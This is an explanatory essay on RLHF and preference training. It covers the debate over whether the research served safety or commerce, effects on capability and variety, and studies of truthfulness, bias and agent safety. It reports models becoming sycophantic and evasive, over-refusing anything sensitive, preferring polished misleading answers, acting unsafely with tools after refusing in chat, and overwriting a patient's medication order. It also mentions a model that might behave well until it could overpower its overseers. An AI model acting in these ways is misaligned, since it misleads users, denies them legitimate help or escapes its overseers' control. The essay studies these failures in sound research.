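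A win rate therefore measures approval and doesn't separate skill from good conduct. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which the models were asked about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list fluently but not quite correctly. Most annotators would presumably choose the explanation, and reasonably so, since GPT-3 didn't answer the question. But they would vote the same way if the explanation were perfect, or if it were worse and sounded just as good.

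### New prompts and new people

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training, so the high win rates show that what the model learned generalised to new requests of a similar kind. Annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did, which fits the reward models' success at predicting unfamiliar annotators' votes. OpenAI also worried that its test prompts favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an early version of that model, but the results barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3.

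The evidence that training carries over to very different tasks is weaker. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models, trained on Reddit posts, summarised news articles nearly as well as people did. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little involved code. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. However, InstructGPT sometimes answered foreign-language requests in English. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the ability and did not measure how often it appeared. They also compared InstructGPT only with GPT-3 here, so the examples don't show how much of the improvement came from the votes and how much from the written demonstrations.

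A model can overapply what its reward model has learned. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and the pumpkin's material. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty, so the reward model may have learned to favour hedging even when the answer is obvious.

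### Did RLHF research serve safety or commerce?

A model that is more useful and better behaved is also easier to sell. OpenAI's researchers had both aims from early on. Synced (2020) reported that they thought aligning more powerful models with human goals would be very important, but "in the short term" they wanted to find out whether human feedback could improve performance on useful tasks. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Some people who were worried about AI risk concluded that research done in the name of safety had mainly improved the product and sped up the race between AI companies.

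Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on simulated robots and Atari games, disagreed. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argues that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to evaluate what a model does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it on their evaluations. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a capable model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in these deeper problems. Once the basic method worked, researchers could study its failures in real systems and use its parts in more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

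Christiano thought RLHF's commercial effect was small. He argued that imitation worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also doubted that holding it back would have made anyone safer, since people would have underestimated what AI could do and then faced a more abrupt change. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

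Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said controversial things, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over that than written examples could. He also doubted that others would soon have built it. The only other leading lab with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined.

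Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed its success to a stronger underlying model, a conversational design and easy access, and would have done about as well with supervised training on good dialogues. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-003, which the company had trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and text-davinci-002, which it had trained without it. But this comparison is limited evidence about the effect of human feedback. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had apparently trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so both models had learned from people's judgments. The two may also have had different training data.

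Habryka drew a different comparison, with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023 and that soon became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might be what makes a chatbot viable as a product. Other commenters thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly. Still, a method can greatly improve a model's worst answers while adding little to the average one, and a large company has good reason to care about the worst. If RLHF did this, much of its commercial value came from better behaviour, and its market success is some evidence that votes improve conduct as well as skill.

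Habryka and Christiano's estimates ended up closer than they began. Habryka was counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure on that definition. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates of the delay are guesses, and neither isolates the effect of RLHF.

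The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that practical alignment work speeds up AI by making it acceptable to customers, investors and governments. This objection would apply even if RLHF worked perfectly. He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls such work "market-supplied safety". Companies will pay for it because it improves their products, while society neglects the protections that no company can sell, such as institutions that stop dangerous technologies from spreading. Militaries and criminals can also adapt the same techniques to other ends.

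Christiano's best answer is an analogy with taxes. Someone who wants lower taxes could lobby against improvements to the tax code, hoping to turn the public against taxes by making them more painful to pay, but that would make things worse for everyone in the meantime. He thinks it similarly unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. The analogy is weaker if Nielsen is right about the danger, because keeping the tax code clumsy doesn't give anyone time to prevent a catastrophe.

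Another commenter argued to Christiano that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He conceded that the strongest case against people like him concerned their part in training language models at all. A later remark by Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, supports that case because it suggests that the wish to train models on human judgments helped motivate larger models. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, he recalled that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF.

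Whether the extra speed was worth it depends on how researchers then used the method. Christiano rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and says new work should address important failures. One of his priorities is training models to answer correctly where human overseers cannot easily judge the results.

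## Do preference comparisons make models more capable?

Training can raise a model's test scores by adding new abilities or by making the model use its existing ones more reliably. If preference comparisons only do the latter, they can't raise scores beyond what the base model's abilities allow.

Letting a model try each problem many times can show whether training enabled it to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and a version trained to reason was right on 93%. But with 16 attempts per problem, every model they tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. The base model could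 already solve nearly all of them, so training mainly made it more reliable.

Preference pairs contributed little to that jump. The model had reached 92% after imitating about 2.3 million worked solutions, before it trained on any pairs. The test is also poorly suited to detecting new abilities when a base model can already solve almost every problem in 16 attempts.

Another check is to compare scores on few-shot tests, where the prompt includes solved examples before the question, with scores on zero-shot tests, where it contains only the question. The examples show a base model what kind of answer the tester wants, which is much of what RLHF teaches. If training raises zero-shot scores but not few-shot scores, the model has probably learned to recognise the task rather than to do it better.

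### Alignment tax and alignment bonus

In 2022, many people were asking whether RLHF would make models less capable, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep this loss small because a large one would give people a reason to prefer more capable but unaligned models.

After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events; and on translation from French to English. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text reduced these declines on every dataset, and annotators liked the answers no less. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

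Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty compares the models' answers only on the training prompts, which were mostly requests for writing. The text GPT-3 was originally trained on covers far more of what it had learned.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language, and found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. Their small models scored much lower after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base models on zero-shot tests, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and about the same on few-shot tests. Bai and colleagues called these gains alignment bonuses. The gains disappeared when the prompt included examples, so they probably reflect better recognition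 of the task more than new knowledge.

RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved coding. After Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it on models already trained on Python code, the models wrote more programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The researchers presume that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

Anthropic's researchers explain the effect of size by pointing to earlier findings that larger models learn more from fine-tuning and forget less of what they already knew. They warn that experiments on small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion. But size may not explain the whole difference between Anthropic's results and OpenAI's. InstructGPT lost ground on four tests, including one of translation, and only HellaSwag was also among Anthropic's seven. Anthropic's models could therefore have become worse at translation without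 affecting their average score.

Preference comparisons may help more with unfamiliar requests. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone in models with 7 billion parameters. RLHF produced better answers throughout, and its lead was larger on instructions with several dependent steps than on the training prompts. When the test moved from Reddit posts to news articles, however, both kinds of model got worse by similar amounts. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of a human annotator, so these results measure predicted approval, not success at tasks with checkable results.

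### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

Exams have answer keys, so they avoid that problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. The two models did about equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. 1Cademy's *Origin of GPT-4 Exam Capabilities in Pre-training* gives the averages as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others, including a 9-point drop on AP Calculus BC.

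This is good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge to GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about whether RLHF made the model more useful, because multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers and so don't show that a base model often fails to attempt the task.

GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. Before, when it gave an option a probability of 80%, that option was correct about 80% of the time. Afterwards, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. Post-training included more than RLHF, but the formula for the best policy suggests how RLHF could have this effect. Suppose a base model gives its most likely option a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that option one point above the others, then at β = 0.5 its probability rises to 92%. The model picks the same option and is right just as often, but it is now overconfident.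 The measurement used the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the letters A to D, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 also became worse at expressing its uncertainty in words.

### What a ranking leaves out

These experiments used limited numbers of noisy votes, so more and better votes might have helped more. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, examined the ideal case of unlimited, error-free votes, including new votes on whatever the model writes. They proved that training on comparisons alone can still fall far short of the best policy, because a vote records which answer won but not by how much.

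The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. A model can answer with strategy A or strategy B, but it cannot identify the kind of prompt before choosing.

| Share of prompts | Value of A's answer | Value of B's answer | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5 | A |
| 40% | 6 | 20 | B |
| Average | 6 | 11 | A, by 60% to 40% |

Strategy A wins most of the votes, but strategy B is almost twice as good on average. If B's 20 were a 7, every vote would stay the same, but B's average would drop to 5.8 and A would be the better choice. A training method that uses only the votes would select the same strategy in both cases, so its choice would be wrong in one of them.

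The difficulty disappears if the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It would then use A on the first kind and B on the second, for an average of 11.6, and training on the votes would teach it to do this. Zhao and colleagues argue that real models often can't, because they encounter far more kinds of prompt than they have ways to sort them. In their mathematical description, a base model is a collection of strategies, and later training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts.

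Their proof uses the theory of elections, treating prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A candidate who is many voters' second choice can lose such a count even if electing that candidate would do the most good overall. Zhao and colleagues show that changing the counting rule does not solve this problem. For any base model and any training method that uses only comparisons, the best possible policy beats the trained one on some task by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result doesn't show how often ordinary tasks have such a gap.

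Noise in real votes can reveal how strongly people prefer an answer if raters make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. If raters followed that formula in the example above, A's one-point lead would win 73% of the votes on the first kind of prompt, and B's 14-point lead would win practically all of them on the second. A's overall share would fall to 44%, and B would win. But Zhao and colleagues prove that under a different relation between value and votes, noisy comparisons can still lead to a very poor policy. Most pairs also get only one vote, so the noise in their votes can't be measured.

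The more direct solution is to ask people how much better an answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five annotators say how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. These judgments distinguish between pairs that an ordinary preference dataset would each record as one win. In one pair, one answer to a question about data structures was a full explanation and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the annotator valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

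The annotators said naming an amount took them roughly 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain votes. The first model had an advantage in that test because it had seen amounts before, but it also did better on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark based on preferences. No money changed hands, so the amounts may not match what people would pay.

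A few scores might be enough to limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a fixed factor, using a number of scores that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The scores could be as simple as flags on especially bad answers.

### Why reasoning suffers more

Careful reasoning is a lot like strategy B. A model that checks its work and sometimes starts again will write longer, messier answers to easy problems that don't need checking, but on hard problems the same habit can make the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Zhao and colleagues found that the vast majority of its reversals served no purpose. The habit can still be worthwhile, because the model can't predict which reversal it will need.

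For instruction following, the strategy that wins the most votes is usually also the best on average, because an answer that ignores the request is worse on almost every prompt. This may be why RLHF helped chatbots much more than it helped with mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether comparisons discourage backtracking. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they chose two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to pick the better one. It chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases, whether it received OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's annotators or only a brief request to choose. Human annotators might choose differently. The test also left out cases in which backtracking corrects a wrong answer, although these would be rare on easy problems.

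Developers could tell annotators not to penalise backtracking, or to call a tie unless one answer is much better. The first instruction works only if someone already knows which habits are valuable. The second suits tasks where most answers either succeed or fail, but it loses the small differences in quality that make comparisons useful for judging prose.

### The loss of variety

RLHF also tends to make a model's answers more alike. This can reduce capability, because someone who samples 16 solutions and keeps the best one gains little if all 16 are the same.

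Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. After RLHF, a model's summaries of the same text were much more similar in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. They found no meaningful difference in how often the summaries contradicted each other. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference either, perhaps because the measures were designed for short texts. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, which is surprising because a strong enough penalty should return the model to its more varied starting point.

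The optimisation may be partly responsible for the narrowing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms, neither of which people strongly prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of the words and the starting model uses both equally often. With β = 0.1, the formulas for the reward and the best policy imply that the trained model will use the more popular word 98% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximising average reward naturally leads to narrowing, even with careful tuning.

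Raters' tastes may add to the problem. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated correctness and helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, annotators tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

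To see what this does to a model, suppose the reward is an answer's true value plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The best policy then becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the starting model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%, they keep those probabilities when there is no bias. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. If α is five times β, it becomes 92% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. They used the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) rather than the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

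Much of the base model's variety survives training. *Verbalized Sampling* asked a model for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke, and the model stopped repeating the same pun. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. RLHF had evidently done more to change which answers the model gave first than to erase the others.

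Supervised fine-tuning can reduce a model's variety more than preference training does. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and DPO another 4%. In the general-purpose version, the losses were 38% and 23%. The reasoning version had imitated just two other models, which may be why it lost so much variety during supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety towards the target, depending on the model and the data.

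Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers. Such narrowing accounted for 38% of the drop in variety on MBPP, a set of programming problems, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format. In creative writing, both trained versions beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons by an AI judge, but the variety of their stories fell by 63%.

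### Rewards from automatic checks

Losing variety also slows further training. *PRISM* (2026) notes that once a model's attempts are all variants of one solution, rewarding the best one teaches the model very little. The slowdown matters because reinforcement learning now often relies on verifiable rewards, in which a program runs the code or checks the final answer. Zhao and colleagues credit these rewards, rather than preference data, with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use.

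Olmo 3 is an example of a model trained with both preference comparisons and verifiable rewards. Its reasoning and general-purpose versions both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 200,000 or more preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts. The last stage has no KL penalty. The penalty is less necessary when a program checks the answers, because the program remains reliable on unfamiliar answers.

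Verifiable rewards don't necessarily add new abilities either. The Olmo team trained versions of the base model with only this kind of reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, these models were right on only 49% to 61% of attempts, about the same as the base model. With 16 attempts at each problem, they solved as many problems as the other models. They kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, since nothing in their training rewarded good stories.

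## Do preference comparisons bring behaviour closer to wider values?

Researchers can't check how a model treats people against an answer key, as they can with a maths problem, so they test narrower qualities that almost everyone wants: a model should not invent facts, insult people, endorse stereotypes or pass on private information. Training on preference comparisons has improved some of these qualities and worsened others, and studies disagree about its effect on truthfulness.

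### InstructGPT

The clearest gain was that InstructGPT invented less content than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested both on closed tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators can check a summary against the supplied text, so their votes were probably a good guide to whether it contained invented content.

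The researchers also had people rate the models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. When the prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to hold back rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. But the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, and even the largest sometimes accepted a false premise, as when it offered several theories for why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

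The results on toxicity depended on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue unfinished texts from RealToxicityPrompts, some of which invite toxic continuations. When the prompt also asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, so the improvement seems to reflect better instruction-following more than a general tendency to avoid toxic text. The least toxic model was one trained only to imitate written examples, but annotators liked its continuations least, perhaps because they were very short or garbled.

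InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets of paired sentences. The researchers counted a model as unbiased if it gave both sentences in a pair equal probability. They measured this with entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and falls towards 0 as the split becomes more uneven. By this measure, asking InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased.

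However, a model can score badly on this measure because it is confident rather than prejudiced. A model that splits its probability 60% to 40% between the two sentences has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one that splits it 90% to 10% has 0.47 bits, whichever sentence contains the stereotype. Preference training tends to make a model's probabilities more extreme, so its score could get worse even if it doesn't favour stereotypes more often. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this, as their models seemed more certain whether or not the favoured sentence was stereotypical.

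OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, even though the researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Any other order would have required difficult design decisions, such as whether the model should write toxic text for a developer who might want it to train a filter. InstructGPT is therefore a test of what happens to other values when annotators judge mainly on helpfulness.

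### Helpful against harmless

Anthropic collected votes on harmlessness separately from votes on helpfulness, which made the conflict between the two measurable. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness votes did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply. A reward model trained only on harmlessness votes also did far worse than chance at picking the more helpful one.

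A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would pick the less harmful reply half the time, so a score well below that means the model has learned to prefer the harmful one. For example, if someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a reward model trained only on votes for helpfulness will tend to pick the plan.

The trained assistants followed the same pattern. Annotators could provoke harmful replies far more easily from models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes were much less harmful and still very helpful. Larger reward models also balanced the two goals better. When the researchers gave harmlessness votes ten times the weight, the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% and the largest's by only 1.5%. The larger models may have been better at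 telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

After votes about harm were added, many early versions at first gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had collected the votes. "I can't answer that" is easy for a model to learn, and few replies are less harmful. Annotators had also picked the *more* harmful of two replies, which then became part of the conversation. The model could therefore learn from the data what to avoid, but it saw few examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request, which might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and recommended that others ask annotators for the best reply instead of the worst.

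Honesty received less attention. Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and annotators often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. RLHF training still improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size.

The reward model had a similar weakness. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75%. But it was confidently wrong on three items, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a fluent explanation of the US presidential election that gave the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

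Their results on bias were hard to interpret. After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences between groups had changed. The large models' gender biases were very similar to those of the base models.

The criteria raters are given therefore have a large effect on which values improve. OpenAI asked raters mainly about helpfulness, and the resulting model would usually help with harmful requests too. Anthropic also asked about harm, which made its model harder to misuse, though early versions learned to be evasive because of how that question was worded. Neither company asked raters to compare answers specifically for stereotypes, and neither found a clear reduction in bias.

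### The same votes, five tests

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether training on votes for general helpfulness and harmlessness also improves more specific qualities. They used four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the winning answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained one copy of the result with a reward model and PPO, and another with DPO. The percentages below are relative changes, averaged over the models and both methods.

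| Test | Change after training | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrong actions | Failures fell by 31% | Both |
| Toxicity | No clear change | Small rise in fine-tuning, small fall after |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | Fell by 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private details | Rose by 12% | Training on comparisons |

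The third column shows that most of the damage to bias and truthfulness came before the models had trained on any pairs. A developer who sees only the finished model might miss this and blame the comparisons for all of these changes. But the votes still contributed to the earlier damage, because they had selected the answers that the models imitated.

The toxicity result suggests how the two stages differ. Li and colleagues found that 5.7% of the winning answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the losing ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the winning answers, including their faults, so it could make the model slightly more toxic. Training on the comparisons could then reverse that increase, because it reinforces the differences between winning and losing answers. If the losses in truthfulness arose in a similar way, better examples might prevent much of them.

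Privacy was the only test where the comparisons caused most of the harm. The user gave the model several people's phone numbers, told it to keep them private, and then asked for one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that votes for helpfulness made the models more willing to comply with the latest request without improving their understanding of privacy. However, the user had supplied the number, so answering revealed nothing new. The test measures whether a model sticks to an earlier restriction, which is relevant to privacy, but not whether it would leak someone's data to a stranger.

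The best and worst results in the table may both partly reflect a tendency to answer "Yes". In the stereotype test, the researchers showed the models 1,152 prejudiced statements and asked whether they agreed. In the ethics test, they described 983 actions, such as squinting at another student's exam, and asked whether each was morally wrong. Both prompts asked for a "Yes" or a "No", and "Yes" was always the biased answer in the stereotype test. It was always the correct answer in the ethics test, because every action was wrong.

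A model that became more inclined to say "Yes" would therefore improve on ethics and get worse on bias. The results fit this pattern, with the models' failures to recognise a wrong falling from 57% to about 39% and their agreement with stereotypes rising from under 40% to over 80%. Li and colleagues attribute the increased agreement with stereotypes to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which could also have contributed to the improvement on ethics. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at recognising wrongs or just more likely to answer "Yes".

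### Why truthfulness rose in 2022 and fell here

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported gains on TruthfulQA, while all four of Li and colleagues' models got worse. Model size is one likely reason, since Anthropic's gains appeared only in its large models and OpenAI's smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, also got worse. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models because earlier research had found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. But size can still change how a model responds to training, as it did in Anthropic's capability tests.

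The training also differed. Li and colleagues used Anthropic's votes, so the votes can't explain why their results differ from Anthropic's. But Anthropic skipped the stage where most of the loss occurred, in which the model learns to imitate winning answers. Its models started from a version trained to behave as if it had read a long prompt about a helpful and honest assistant. OpenAI did fine-tune on examples, but screened annotators had written them. It also told annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty.

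The test format may also matter. OpenAI's models answered in their own words and people judged the answers. Li and colleagues' models had to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five, which is difficult for a small model. In one published example, which asks whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, the model gave the number of the first option with the text of the second, which contradicts the first. Errors like this can lower a score even when the model has not become more likely to mislead anyone. None of the three studies varied model size, training and format separately, so how much each one matters is unknown.

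### Do these tests measure more than capability?

A model may score well on TruthfulQA simply because it knows more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They scored 26 chat models on capability, using 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on tests of behaviour. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave worse.

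| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday wrongs | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates the answers highly | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | The public votes for the answers | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Doesn't favour stereotypes | 29% |
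| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of capability had an average correlation of 68% with each other. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the tests closest to what RLHF optimises, correlated with capability about as strongly as an ordinary test of reasoning would. People prefer competent assistants, so winning votes is poor evidence that a model behaves well in other respects.

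However, a correlation across models doesn't show what changed within one model. InstructGPT had the same pretraining as GPT-3 but gave true and informative answers about twice as often. RLHF added little knowledge, so the gain was not just one of capability. The companies with the strongest models may also do the most preference training, which would make good behaviour and capability rise together. Ren and colleagues partly address this concern, because they found that TruthfulQA scores had a 70% correlation with capability even among base models, which had no preference training.

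A test whose scores correlate negatively with capability is harder to dismiss as just another measure of capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise a wrong action, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures how it acts when harmful choices help it succeed in a game. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowing about ethics and acting on it are separate qualities, though they warn that each new test needs its own check. Li and colleagues found a clear improvement only on questions from ETHICS, which is evidence about what the models recognise but little evidence about what they would do.

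### From answers to actions

In a chat, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent can send money or delete files itself. Most preference comparisons have been between pieces of text, so a model trained on them may learn to write refusals without learning to avoid taking the same actions as an agent.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters handled matching requests in chat and with simulated tools. The tools included ones for changing a student's grade and sending a bank transfer. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action once it had tools. Command R had the lowest figure, partly because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe.

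The requests with tools often named the tool to use, so their wording may account for some of the difference. Reminding the models about safety reduced the share of unsafe actions from 25% to 3% in Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% in Alibaba's Qwen3. Gemma could evidently avoid most of these unsafe actions, but did not do so without the reminder. *Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design, found a gap between safe text and safe actions in every model it tested, including frontier ones.

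Refusing is not always the safe choice for an agent. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks that were mostly legitimate but easy to do dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say how much. The open model Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's existing order. All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, and they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information. Their developers' safety training had apparently not prepared them for this kind of task.

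Comparisons between *actions* worked much better. Plaut collected complete attempts at the tasks, had AI evaluators score each one for safety and helpfulness, and trained four models with DPO on pairs whose scores differed clearly. After training on safety, Qwen 2.5 asked the user to confirm the dose. Safety also improved on tasks outside the training data and under a different AI evaluator. When Plaut then trained the models on helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained on helpfulness alone. Earlier studies of chat models had often found that further training easily undid their safety.

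The models became less helpful as they became safer. Across all the training runs, a straight line relating the two qualities accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on both at once only moved the models to another point on that line. Yet the data included attempts that scored highly on both, for instance by looking up the missing information before acting. Plaut had fewer pairs for the combined training, which may be why the models didn't learn to do this. The evaluators were AI models, so the experiment is evidence about comparisons as a training method, not about what human raters would notice.

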